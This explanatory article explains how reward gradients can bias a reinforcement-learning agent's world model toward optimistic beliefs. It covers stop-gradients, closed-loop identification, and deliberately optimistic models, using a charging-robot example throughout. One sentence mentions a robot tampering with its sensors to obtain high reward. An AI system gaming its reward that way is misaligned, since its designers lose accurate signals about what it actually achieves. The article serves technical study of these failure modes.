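# Keeping reward out of an agent's world model: reward gradients, stop-gradients and wishful thinking

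## Agents that learn a world model and use it to earn reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for teaching a program, the agent, to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Some agents also learn a world model, made up of neural networks that predict what will happen next and how that depends on what the agent does. The agent can use this model to try out a plan before acting on it. The networks that predict and the networks that choose actions usually learn from the same experience, and often one feeds into the other, so a training signal meant to improve the agent's choices can also change its predictions. Some researchers deliberately block this influence, while others rely on it.

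### A robot looking for its charger

Suppose a small robot has to find its charging dock in an office. Ten times a second, its camera takes an image, the *observation*, and its control program responds with an *action*, such as a command to turn left or roll forward. The *state* is the full situation, including where the robot stands, which doors are open, and how much charge remains. A camera image shows only part of the state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, gives the example of a picture of a door that could come from many places in a building, where the right move may differ between them. So the agent needs an internal summary of what it has seen so far.

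After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. Suppose the robot earns 1 for docking and 0 at every other step. What it should maximise is the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards, with each one shrunk by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a dock 15 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, and a dock 17 steps away is worth about 0.84, so the shorter route scores higher. Murphy also interprets γ as the probability that the interaction continues at each step. Under that interpretation, γ = 0.95 gives our robot a horizon of roughly two seconds, which is far too short if the charger is down the hall.

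The *policy*, or actor, is the learned rule that picks an action. The *value function*, or critic, is a learned estimate of the expected return from a given state if the agent keeps following its policy. It should be high in front of the dock and low in a distant storeroom. Because the return satisfies Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, the agent can correct a value estimate long before the robot docks. It moves the estimate for the current moment toward the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the next moment.

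### The parts and the training cycle

An agent can learn a policy and a value function by trial and error, without predicting anything else. This is called model-free learning, and it takes a lot of experience. Murphy notes that strong model-free agents need millions of frames to play Atari video games at a level people reach in minutes, and that OpenAI's controller for a robot hand needed 100 years' worth of simulated experience to learn to handle a Rubik's cube. A robot learning in a real office could not practice for that long.

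A model-based agent does much of its practice in situations it predicts. In the charger robot, an *encoder* turns each camera image into a *latent state*, a short list of perhaps a few dozen numbers. Many designs add a memory that carries information from earlier images, which helps with the look-alike doors. A *dynamics model* predicts the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action, and a *reward predictor* estimates the reward that goes with it. The value function and the policy also take the latent state as input, rather than the camera image.

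The encoder and the dynamics model are the core of the world model. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts the reward and value functions as parts of it. The narrower usage is more helpful here because it separates what the agent predicts about the office from how good it expects things to be. The latent state and the predictions made from it are the closest thing such an agent has to beliefs.

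Training usually runs in a cycle. The robot drives around under its current policy and stores the images, actions and rewards. The agent then fits the world model to the stored sequences. Next, it picks starting points from the store, rolls the policy forward inside the dynamics model, and uses the predicted rewards and values to improve the policy. The robot then drives again to collect new data, because the improved policy takes it to places it has rarely visited, where the model was trained on little data and may be badly wrong.

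*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dreamer, an agent that starts with five episodes of random actions, then alternates 100 training updates with one new episode. Each imagined trajectory is 15 steps of latent states, with no images, so the agent can imagine thousands in parallel. Over 20 simulated control tasks, Dreamer reached an average score of 823 after 5 million steps in the environment, while the best model-free agent in the comparison reached 786 after 100 million.

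Some agents search over imagined action sequences before every move instead of relying on a trained policy. This is slower, but Murphy points out that it lets one world model work with any reward function. The world model and the reward model can also be very large. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), a robot policy learns inside a video generator that predicts camera images from actions, and a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, supplies the reward.

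### What a loss can reach

Each of these networks is a long formula with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad the network's output is, for example the squared difference between the predicted and real reward. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step moves every parameter slightly against its gradient, which usually lowers the loss.

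*Backpropagation* is the standard way to compute the gradient. The computer runs the network forward from input to loss, then works backward from the loss using the chain rule of calculus. The chain rule gives an early parameter's effect on the loss by multiplying its effect on the next stage by that stage's effect on the one after, and so on to the loss. Any parameter that contributed to the output gets a gradient this way, whatever the designer intended it to do.

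A toy version of the robot shows the consequence. Its encoder has one parameter, w = 0.5, which multiplies a pixel of brightness 1 to give a latent state of 0.5. The reward predictor multiplies the latent state by its own parameter, u = 2, and forecasts a reward of 1. A second predictor multiplies the same latent state by 4 and correctly forecasts that the dock is 2 metres away. The robot has not docked, so the true reward is 0 and the squared error is 1. The chain rule gives a gradient of 1 for u and 4 for w. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 reduces u to 1.9 and w to 0.1. The reward forecast improves from 1 to 0.19, but the distance forecast, which was correct, falls from 2 metres to 0.4 metres.

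If the agent also trains on distance errors, that second loss will push w back up. In this example, setting w to 0.5 and u to 0 satisfies both losses. A real encoder has limited capacity, and a latent state that suits one loss may not suit the other. The relative weights the designer gives the losses then help determine what the encoder keeps.

*How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) defines a *stop-gradient* as an operation that leaves a number unchanged on the forward pass and returns a gradient of zero on the backward pass. A loss therefore cannot change a parameter that affects it only through a stop-gradient. With a stop-gradient between the toy encoder and the reward predictor, the same training step leaves w at 0.5 and the distance forecast at 2 metres. The reward forecast improves only to 0.95, less than it would without the stop-gradient,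 because the step can correct it only by changing u.

### Learning from the next image

A world model that isn't trained on reward is usually trained by *self-supervised learning*, in which the recorded data supply the right answers, so no person has to label them. When the robot rolls forward, for example, the next camera image shows what the model should have predicted. Oh (2026) explains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that language models learn from text in the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), which the text already contains. World models are commonly trained to reconstruct the image from the latent state, or to predict the next latent state, which is then compared with the one the encoder produces from the next image.

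This signal is rich, because the images in the Dreamer experiments measure 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, which makes 12,288 numbers per step. The reward is one number, and for the charger robot it is nearly always 0. Hafner and colleagues tested how much this matters by training Dreamer's world model in three ways. Image reconstruction worked best on most tasks. With a contrastive loss, which trains the latent state to match its own image better than other images, the agent solved about half of the tasks. Reward prediction alone was not enough. Images help when data is limited and rewards are sparse, but Hafner and colleagues expect that a large and varied dataset would let an agent learn a sufficient latent state from rewards alone.

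The losses that do involve reward come in two kinds, and much of the later argument depends on the difference. A *return-predicting loss* pushes parameters toward accurate forecasts of reward or value, whether high or low. If the robot is stuck behind a cabinet, this loss lowers an estimate that is too high. A *return-maximising loss* pushes parameters toward higher expected reward, as policy training does. We call any change that either kind of loss makes to the world model *reward leakage*. Examples range from an encoder that learns to pick out the dock because docks predict reward to a dynamics model that drifts toward forecasts of high reward. The term does not imply that every case is harmful.

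### Three ways to connect the losses to the parts

The car-racing agent in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) has the cleanest separation between reward and the world model. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 drives with random actions and trained an encoder to compress each frame into 32 numbers from which a decoder could redraw it. They then trained a dynamics model to predict the next frame's 32 numbers. After that, they used reward to train the policy, which had 867 parameters, compared with more than four million in the encoder and decoder. An evolutionary search set the policy's parameters by trying many variants and favouring those that scored well. This search involves no backpropagation, so reward could not influence the world model.

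The agent averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, above the 900 needed to solve the game. Ha and Schmidhuber knew of no earlier agent that had solved it. A policy given the encoder's output but not the dynamics model's memory averaged 632. Predictions learned without any reward evidently contained what the policy needed, at least in a game simple enough for random driving to show most of it. The separation between model and reward was less strict in their second experiment, in which the agent dodges fireballs and is scored on how long it survives. There the dynamics model also learned to predict the agent's death. Since death determines the score, this gave the model information about reward. For harder tasks, they proposed a repeated training cycle in which the model would predict rewards directly.

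*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this three-part split as the pattern that later designs inherit and modify. TD-MPC, a family of agents for robot control, modifies it by having the value function and the world model share an encoder that both train. According to *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), TD-MPC's encoder, dynamics model and reward predictor are trained for control, not to reconstruct the observation. Murphy lists the errors in predicted reward, value and next latent state as the losses that train the encoder and dynamics model. The list does not include the policy's loss.

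MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing agent, trains all its parts, including the world model, on the sum of its reward, value and policy losses. It has no loss for predicting observations. The table shows which parts each loss updates.

| Loss | Fully separated (car-racing agent) | Shared encoder (TD-MPC) | Fully joint (MuZero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | Encoder | No such loss | No such loss |
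| Next latent state | Dynamics model | Encoder, dynamics model | No such loss |
| Reward prediction | No such loss | Encoder, dynamics model, reward predictor | Encoder, dynamics model (which also outputs the reward) |
| Value prediction | No such loss | Encoder, dynamics model, value function | Encoder, dynamics model, value function |
| Policy | Policy | Policy | Encoder, dynamics model, policy |

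Dreamer falls between the first two columns. Its reward-prediction and reconstruction losses both update the encoder and the dynamics model, while its value and policy losses update only the value function and the policy. So it has some reward leakage, all of it from a return-predicting loss.

The terms used in the literature are a poor guide to these differences. Oh's tutorial describes Dreamer as trained end to end, with all components optimised simultaneously, but its pseudo-code gives the world model, the critic and the actor separate losses and updates. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses "jointly trained" for designs as different as Dreamer and TD-MPC. Two networks can train at the same time without gradients from either one's loss reaching the other, so one has to trace the gradients to find out what shapes a world model.

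A designer must choose which of these losses can change what the agent believes, and Oh gives reasons on both sides. A dynamics model trained without the reward stays useful when the task changes. If the robot is sent to fetch the mail instead, the model's predictions about corridors and doors still hold. But an agent trained in separate stages cannot adapt its latent state to its task. If the encoder uses its few dozen numbers to represent the carpet pattern and leaves out the small green light on the dock, the policy cannot recover that information.

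## How training for reward can distort a prediction

A training step changes φ, all the parameters of the encoder and the dynamics model, by following the gradients of several losses at once. If repeating the step from the same starting φ and on the same data, but without the reward, value and policy losses, gives a different result, reward has leaked into the world model. The leakage is the difference between the two resulting values of φ.

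A reward gradient can pass through a world model without changing the model's parameters, φ. In *Learning Policies for Continuous Control via Transition Models* (2022), the policy's training signal runs backward through the dynamics model, because an action affects later rewards only through the states it leads to. The signal updates only the policy, and the dynamics model learns separately from its own prediction errors. Reward would leak into the model if the same step also updated φ.

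Training a model to maximise return favours predictions of good outcomes. A loss that only predicts return does not have this effect, though it can distort the model in other ways.

### The gradient toward good outcomes

In an imagined rollout, the policy gives the probability of each action, π(a | s), and the dynamics model gives the probability of each next state, p(s′ | s, a; φ). If μ(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, the probability of a whole trajectory τ is the product

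P(τ) = μ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀; φ) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁; φ) · …

Let R(τ) be the return of that trajectory. The predicted return, J(φ, π) = Σ P(τ) R(τ), is the average of R(τ) over all the trajectories the model can generate, weighted by their probability. Suppose for now that the reward function is fixed, so that φ affects J only through P(τ).

The derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P, so ∇P = P ∇log P. This identity, the log-derivative trick, gives

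∇φ J = Σ R(τ) ∇φ P(τ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇φ log P(τ)

The logarithm turns the long product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the policy don't contain φ, so their gradients are zero. The rest is an average over imagined trajectories, which Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, estimate by sampling:

∇φ J = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇φ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ; φ) ]

The standard formula for training a policy with parameters θ, the policy gradient, looks almost the same:

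∇θ J = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

The only change is that the transition replaces the action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the policy's version from the same product, with the real environment supplying the transitions. The environment's terms drop out of that version, so an agent can improve its policy without knowing how the environment works. In the model's version, the policy's terms drop out instead. A step along ∇φ J makes the *next states* that led to high returns more likely, just as a step along the policy gradient does for actions. The formula has no term for what the robot's camera recorded.

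*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) gives a formula for how training for reward changes the model's prediction at a single step. The formula weights each transition by r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects from taking action a in state s. This raises the model's probability of next states that turn out better than expected for that action and lowers its probability of worse ones. The paper describes the model as a policy whose "action" is to pick the next state. Its algorithm follows the gradient in the opposite direction, making the model pessimistic so that the agent stays cautious where it has little data.

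*Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states the same gradient as a "transition gradient theorem". This gradient has a legitimate use when the agent can change its environment. Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2018), in *Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a driver who can fit different tyres or change the engine settings. Raising J through φ improves the car if φ describes the car itself, but only makes the driver overconfident if φ describes the driver's beliefs about a car that stays as it is.

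If φ also includes the reward predictor's parameters, the gradient has a second term, which raises the predicted rewards directly. Training can then raise both the reward the agent predicts for a state and its predicted chance of reaching that state.

### A door that opens one time in five

Suppose the charger robot can try a door that is unlocked on 20% of attempts. Behind it is a dock that pays 1, and a locked door pays 0. The model's only parameter is its belief p that the door will open. The agent trains p to maximise

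0.2 log p + 0.8 log(1 − p) + αp

The first two terms are the expected log-likelihood, a standard measure of how well the belief fits what happens, and they are largest at p = 0.2. The last term is the predicted reward, and α is the weight the designer gives it. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by p(1 − p) gives

p − 0.2 = αp(1 − p)

The left side is the distance between the belief and the truth. The right side is the influence of reward on the belief, which is proportional to the variance of the predicted outcome, p(1 − p). This influence is therefore strongest when p is 1/2 and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

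Once the robot has learned p, a second dock opens that always pays 0.3. The robot should now ignore the door.

| α | Belief that the door opens | Robot's choice | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | Second dock | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.217 | Second dock | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.447 | Door | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.847 | Door | 0.2 |

The robot starts choosing wrongly when its belief passes 0.3. Putting p = 0.3 into the equation gives α = 0.1/0.21, or about 0.48. When α is below 0.48, the belief is wrong but the robot still makes the right choice and loses no reward. Above that, it gets 0.1 less reward per try, a third of what the second dock would have given. The loss stays at 0.1 however large α becomes, because the robot is already making the wrong choice. But a larger α can also make the robot reject better alternatives. If the second dock gave a reward of 0.8, the robot with α = 5 would still pick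 the door and would lose 0.6 per try.

More data doesn't fix this, because the expected log-likelihood already describes what the robot would see over unlimited attempts. At α = 1, the belief stays at 0.447. In the classical theory that Mete and colleagues build on, the model converges to the truth only if α shrinks toward zero as data accumulate.

The values of α in this example don't carry over to real agents, where the scale of the returns and the length of the rollouts differ. Mete and colleagues found that α = 0.1 already led to poor performance on a simulated task where the agent swings up and balances a pole, and their main experiments used 0.0001. Small biases can also compound over a rollout. If a route needed five such doors to open, and the model gave each a probability of 0.217 instead of 0.2, it would overestimate the chance of getting through by about 50%.

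How strongly reward distorts p also depends on the policy. The table assumes that the robot always tries the door while learning p. If it tried the door in only a fraction q of its imagined rollouts and took the second dock in the rest, the weight on p would be αq. If no rollouts tried the door, reward would not distort p, which would settle back to 0.2. As the policy comes to favour the door, more rollouts try it, which strengthens the bias that made the door attractive.

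### Losses that also count bad news

The same belief can also be trained with a return-predicting loss, the squared difference between the forecast p and the reward the robot receives. On average, the derivative of this loss is 2(p − 0.2), so training moves the belief toward 0.2 from either side. Adding this loss to log-likelihood training, with any weight, leaves the best belief at exactly 0.2.

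As with the toy encoder, such a loss can still change what the latent state represents. The state may represent things that predict reward, such as a light that shows whether the door is locked, in preference to everything else, but the forecasts don't become more optimistic.

A return-predicting loss can still bias a probability if the agent calculates the loss carelessly. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) studied losses that compare the value of one outcome sampled from the model with the value of a real outcome. In the door example, the two outcomes differ with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, which is smallest when p is 0. Minimising this loss would therefore train the robot to predict that the door never opens. If the door opened 80% of the time, the same loss would push p to 1.

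So the model errs toward certainty, whether the more likely outcome is good or bad. Voelcker and colleagues show that the sampled loss equals the intended error plus the variance of the model's value predictions, so the model can lower its loss by becoming less random. They correct this by drawing at least two imagined outcomes, using them to estimate the variance, and subtracting it from the loss. In the door example, the belief that minimizes the loss is then 0.2 again. In tests on small, randomly generated environments with a random model, the correction made no difference when the environment was nearly deterministic, but helped as the environment became more random.

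A deterministic model avoids the problem because its predictions have no variance to reduce. It can predict a single latent state with a value of 0.2, which is the right value even though the door will never be one-fifth open.

### When two observations come to look alike

Training the encoder on a policy loss can distort predictions even if the dynamics model's parameters never change. Suppose the agent sees either its charging dock straight ahead or a poster with a life-size photograph of the dock, with the real dock around the corner past the poster. From across the room, the best action in both cases is to roll forward. The policy loss therefore doesn't train the encoder to distinguish the two images, and the encoder may map both to the same latent state. The dynamics model then receives identical inputs and has to make identical predictions.

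*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) analyses how far this distortion can go. It defines an optimal encoder as one that allows the lowest possible loss with the fewest latent states. In its example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The optimal encoder for the agent's policy has two latent states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". A dynamics model that used this encoder could not predict the next latent state from the current one, because the current one carries no information about it.

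They also tested for the effect in model-free agents trained on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. Some agents had one encoder for both the policy and the value function, and others had a separate encoder for each. They measured how easily two consecutive latent states could be told apart from two unrelated ones. Compared with the shared encoder, this measure was 96% lower for the policy's own encoder and 324% higher for the value function's. This suggests that a loss for predicting return can preserve much of what a dynamics model needs, while a policy loss alone may discard nearly all of it. However, the value function's encoder also held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, which makes it easier to memorise levels.

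Merging two observations is harmless compression if the agent never needs to tell them apart. A policy that only has to choose the next move can safely merge them if the same action is best in both. A planner needs a stricter condition because it will use the merged state to predict what happens next. It can safely merge them if every action leads to the same rewards and the same later latent states in both cases. Two views of the dock under different lighting would meet this condition.

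Suppose a robot's world model maps images of its charging dock and images of a poster of the dock to the same latent states. If half of these images show the real dock, a well-trained dynamics model will predict that rolling forward leads to a charge half of the time. That is correct on average, but rolling forward always leads to a charge at the real dock and never does at the poster. When the robot faces the poster with a nearly empty battery, the model still predicts a 50% chance of charging, and no amount of training on those latent states can correct the error.

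Some policy losses not only fail to penalise the encoder for confusing the poster with the dock, but can reward it for doing so. Suppose the agent trains its policy by maximising the value function's estimate at the current latent state, and lets the gradient flow into the encoder. The encoder can then raise the estimate by giving the poster the latent state of the dock, which has a high value. This is a form of wishful thinking even if the dynamics model is perfect, because a loss that maximises return is changing the agent's perception. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) prevents this by stopping the policy's gradient before it reaches the image-processing layers that the policy shares with the value function, so that only the value function's loss can change those layers.

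### Harder cases

Dreamer's reward predictor, which shares its latent state with image reconstruction, is a case of return-predicting leakage. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the training objective for such models, which adds the log-likelihood of the reward to that of the image. The model therefore learns in the same way from a reward that is lower than predicted as from one that is higher.

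Value targets are less clear-cut because they usually include the agent's own estimate of the next state's value, an approach called bootstrapping. The loss is still return-predicting, since it lowers any forecast that exceeds the target, but the target may itself be too high. If the value function wrongly values the door at 0.5, the loss will train the world model to predict states worth 0.5, and the model will be too optimistic until real rewards correct the estimate.

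Bootstrapping can also go wrong when the model is perfect. *λ-models* (2023) reports that MuZero's way of training the model and the value function together gives biased results in random environments, even if it can learn the correct model. Voelcker and colleagues attribute the bias to pairing an imagined outcome with a separately drawn real one. In the door example, the robot might imagine the door opening and compare the value of that state with the outcome of an attempt that failed. Over many attempts, both the "open" and "locked" values move toward 0.2. The average is right, but the agent can no longer tell which state is better.

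A return-maximising loss can distort predictions even in a deterministic world with plenty of data. Suppose the door is always locked and the robot has tried it thousands of times. With 0 in place of 0.2, the equation from the door example gives p = 0 when α is at most 1. For larger α, the best compromise between accuracy and reward is p = 1 − 1/α. At α = 5, the robot predicts an 80% chance that the door is unlocked, although it never has been.

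A stricter accuracy term prevents this. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) use a penalty that grows with how much the model overestimates the probability of an imagined transition, and is infinite if the transition cannot happen. Under their objective, the best model gives each trajectory a probability proportional to its true probability times its return. A trajectory with a true probability of zero stays at zero however high its return, so in a deterministic world the best model is exactly right.

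A neural network can be uncertain about a deterministic world. In this case, the network's limited capacity kept it from representing the simulated physics exactly, and the return-maximising term could shift its predictions where it was uncertain. In a task where a robot arm has to move a puck, the model predicted that the puck would slide toward the gripper before the arm had touched it. Any model of a real office will also be inexact, so a deterministic world offers little protection against this distortion in practice.

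A model can also be optimistic without leakage. Berger and colleagues trained Dreamer-type agents on four simulated control tasks, had each model predict 50 steps ahead, and then ran the same actions in the simulator. The predicted rewards were systematically too high, although no return-maximising loss had reached the model. When the model received a fresh image at every step, its reward predictions were accurate. Berger and colleagues suggest that long rollouts drift toward familiar latent states, which in these tasks tend to be states where the agent was doing well.

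Three other problems may look like leakage but can occur even when no reward, value or policy loss changes φ. In model exploitation, training steers the policy towards errors already in the model. An agent's actions also determine what data it collects, so a robot that stops trying a door may never learn that someone has unlocked it. Finally, a robot that tampers with its sensors changes their readings, perhaps because its model correctly predicted that this would produce a high reward.

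## World models made optimistic on purpose

A robot that has stopped trying a locked door will not notice when someone unlocks it. Several methods deliberately make the world model optimistic so that the agent goes back and checks. They do this by adding a controlled amount of a return-maximising loss to the model's training, so they provide the most direct evidence of what happens when reward leaks into a world model.

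### A wrong belief that the data never contradict

Suppose the charger robot's door now opens on half of all attempts, so trying for the dock behind it gives an average reward of 0.5. The second dock still gives 0.3. The robot tries the door ten times and finds it open only twice; the chance of two or fewer is about 5%. It then applies *certainty equivalence*, which means it fits its model to the data as closely as it can and acts as though the model were exactly right. Its model now puts the door's chance of opening at 20%, so the robot goes to the second dock and receives 0.3, as the model predicted. It collects no more data about the door, so for as long as it runs it averages 0.2 less per charge than it could.

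This is the *closed-loop identification problem*. The loop is closed because the model determines the actions, and the actions determine the data that train the model. In *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, Borkar and Varaiya (1979) showed that such an agent settles on a model that correctly predicts the results of the actions it keeps taking but can still be wrong about every other action.

The problem disappears if any two candidate models make different predictions for every action in every state, because then every action helps the agent tell them apart. But *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) points out that this condition fails even in a simple choice between two options. The second dock gives a reward of 0.3 whether the door opens 20% or 50% of the time, so the agent learns nothing about the door by visiting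 it.

Dreamer-type agents also fit a model to their own data and then train a policy inside it. Mete and colleagues compare this to certainty equivalence in their 2026 paper on optimistic world models. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) draws a similar analogy for language models that learn from one another's outputs. There too, the data are correlated, the learners may explore too little, and the feedback changes as they learn.

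The errors that survive this process lean in one direction. Let m be the model the agent settles on, π the policy it follows, and p the real environment. J(m, π) is the average reward that m predicts for π, and J\*(m) is the highest average reward that any policy could earn if m were true. Since m is right about the agent's own actions, J(m, π) = J(p, π). Since π is the best policy according to m, J(m, π) = J\*(m). And since π can't beat the best policy in the real environment, J(p, π) ≤ J\*(p). Together these give

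J\*(m) ≤ J\*(p)

In the example, the robot thinks 0.3 is the best it can do, but the true figure is 0.5. The opposite error would not have lasted, because a robot that overrated the door would have kept trying it and discovered the mistake.

### The 1982 remedy

Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, proposed a bias in the other direction. Their method, *reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation*, favours models in which the agent could do well. In the form given in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2020), the agent picks the model m that maximises

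α(t) J\*(m) + Σ log m(s′ | s, a)

The sum runs over the t transitions the agent has observed so far. The weight α(t) must grow without limit as t increases, but α(t)/t must shrink to zero.

For the robot with two openings in ten tries, J\*(m) is the larger of 0.3 and its belief p about the door. While α(t) is small, the best belief is still exactly 0.2, because raising it a little would fit the data worse without increasing J\*(m). Once α(t) passes about 9.1, the best belief jumps to 0.42 and the robot tries the door again. If α(t) is 2 log t, this happens after about 93 charges. If the door actually opens half the time, further attempts soon raise the belief above 0.3 on the evidence alone.

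When the door really opens only 20% of the time, the robot's extra attempts are wasted, so the method has to keep them rare. The weight needed to send the robot back rises by about 0.9 with each attempt, so the number of attempts grows only as fast as α(t). After a million charges, the robot will have tried the door about 30 times, losing 0.1 per try on average, or about 3 in total. With the weight fixed at 5, the robot would never have gone back after its ten unlucky tries. With a weight of 0.1t, which grows as fast as the data, it would try the bad door on about 11% of charges forever.

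Dividing the formula by t turns the sum into an average, as in the door example, where α was fixed. The weight on reward is then α(t)/t. So this weight must shrink to zero, but more slowly than 1/t.

The proof needs both conditions. Because α(t) grows without limit, the highest reward achievable in the model the agent settles on is at least the highest achievable in the real environment, J\*(m) ≥ J\*(p). Because α(t) grows more slowly than the data, the model must still be accurate about the results of the actions the agent takes, so the agent earns the reward the model predicts. It therefore earns at least J\*(p), which is also the most any agent can earn. Over an infinite run, Kumar and Becker's controllers match the average performance of one that knew the transition probabilities from the start.

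An agent could satisfy that result and still learn arbitrarily slowly. Mete and colleagues showed in 2020 that the total reward lost in T steps grows only in proportion to log T, and in their simulations the method beat two standard exploration algorithms. Their theorem is little help in choosing a weight, because it requires α(t) to include a constant that depends on the gap between the best policy and the second best, which an agent cannot know in advance. For an environment with ten states and two actions, where that gap and the smallest transition probability are both 0.1, the constant would have to exceed 100,000.

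In a related family of methods, the agent works out which models are plausible given its data and picks the most rewarding one. *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* (2026) does this for quantum systems, with a confidence region built around the maximum likelihood estimate. Mete and colleagues (2026) describe this approach and their own, which adds a reward term, as two ways of writing the same optimisation problem. The first limits how far the model may stray from the data, while the second penalises straying. They use the reward term because it avoids computing the plausible region, which is difficult for a large neural network.

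### Reasoning backward from success

Optimistic models also came out of a quite different idea, *control as inference*, which treats choosing actions as a problem of working out what probably happened. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial, adds a yes-or-no variable to each time step that records whether the agent acted optimally. The probability of "yes" is proportional to exp(r), where r is the reward. One then assumes that the answer was "yes" at every step and infers which actions the agent took. The probability of a trajectory under this assumption is proportional to

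P(τ) exp(total reward of τ)

In a deterministic world, this assumption gives high probability to good actions without changing the predicted dynamics. In a random world, it also changes the agent's beliefs about chance outcomes. Someone who hears that the robot recharged behind the door can infer that the door was open, but it would be a mistake to plan as though it will be open next time.

The door example shows how this misleads a planner. If the rewards are doubled, the dock behind the door gives a reward of 2 and the second dock gives 0.6. If the door opens 20% of the time, trying it has an expected reward of 0.4, so the robot should choose the second dock. The inference method instead values the door at log(0.2e² + 0.8), or about 0.82, and ranks it above the second dock. Given success, the method assigns a 65% probability to the door being open.

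Levine calls the resulting behaviour risk-seeking, because one very good outcome can dominate the estimate even if other outcomes are likely and terrible. In effect, the agent assumes that it has some control over the dynamics, subject to a penalty, and uses this control to rule out unlikely disasters. Levine corrects this by holding the dynamics at their true values and inferring only the policy. The value of the door is then the ordinary average of 0.4, and the robot goes to the second dock. Avoiding this risk-seeking is the main reason that methods of this kind usually keep the dynamics fixed.

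Holding the dynamics fixed does not help an agent discover them. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) criticises the standard framing because reinforcement learning is about controlling an unknown system, and reviews a modified version that treats learning about the system as part of the problem.

*Variational Model-based Policy Optimization* (Chow, Ryu and colleagues, 2020) introduces VMBPO, an algorithm that trains the dynamics model and the policy on one objective. A survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), credits it as the first of its kind. Because the objective is shared, a change that improves the model's score also serves the policy. The best model under this objective multiplies the true probability of each next state by exp(V), where V is the value of that state, and then rescales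 the results to add up to 1. The agent practises on transitions drawn from this model. Each round of training has two steps, and VMBPO uses the model in both. On several simulated control tasks, it needed less experience than a variant that practised on the model in only one step.

Eysenbach and colleagues found that VMBPO maximises, to a first approximation, the expected return plus a bonus proportional to the variance of the return, so the agent will accept a lower average return in exchange for higher variance. They tested this in an environment with three states, where moving right led to a slightly higher reward than moving left, but a "wind" on the right blew the agent away half of the time. VMBPO learned to go right, although left was the better choice.

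### Optimism with a penalty attached

Mismatched No More, the algorithm that Eysenbach and colleagues proposed instead, also trains the model and policy together and produces an optimistic model. Its ideal model weights each trajectory's true probability by its return, P(τ)R(τ), so two equally likely outcomes with returns of 3 and 1 get probabilities of 75% and 25%. VMBPO's exponential weighting would give them 88% and 12%. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, Mismatched No More's probabilities stay the same, but VMBPO's probability for the better outcome rises to almost 100% unless someone retunes its temperature setting.

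Training a policy on such a model would ordinarily lead to overestimated returns. In this example, the model predicts an average return of 2.5, while the true average is 2. Mismatched No More prevents this by penalizing the optimism. The score for each outcome is the logarithm of its return plus log(p/q), where p is its true probability and q is its probability in the model, so an outcome that the model makes too likely gets a lower score. The next table shows the scores, converted back from logarithms to returns, for three probabilities that the model could assign to the better outcome.

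| Belief in the better outcome | Return the model predicts | Return after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 2.0 | 1.73 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 1.86 |

The penalised figure never exceeds the true average of 2, whatever the model predicts, and it reaches 2 at exactly 75%. The objective is therefore a lower bound on the agent's real return, and raising it raises a guaranteed minimum even though the model is wrong. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the bound can equal the true return only for a more complex version of the objective, which they did not manage to turn into an algorithm. The simpler version they ran is still a lower bound, but may stay below the true return.

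The agent doesn't know p, so it has to estimate the penalty. It trains a *classifier*, a network that takes a transition and outputs the probability C that it came from the real environment rather than the model. If the classifier is perfect, log(C/(1 − C)) equals log(p/q), but the guarantee can fail if it isn't.

In a 10-by-10 grid with a reward only at the goal, random noise knocked the agent into neighbouring squares with equal probability. In the trained model, this noise tended to push the agent toward the goal. An agent that practised on this model learned the task faster than one that practised on a perfect model of the grid. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute this to the optimism, which is plausible because practice runs that drift toward the goal reach the reward more often and so give the agent more to learn from. They tested the policy under the real dynamics, so the false noise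 did not inflate the result.

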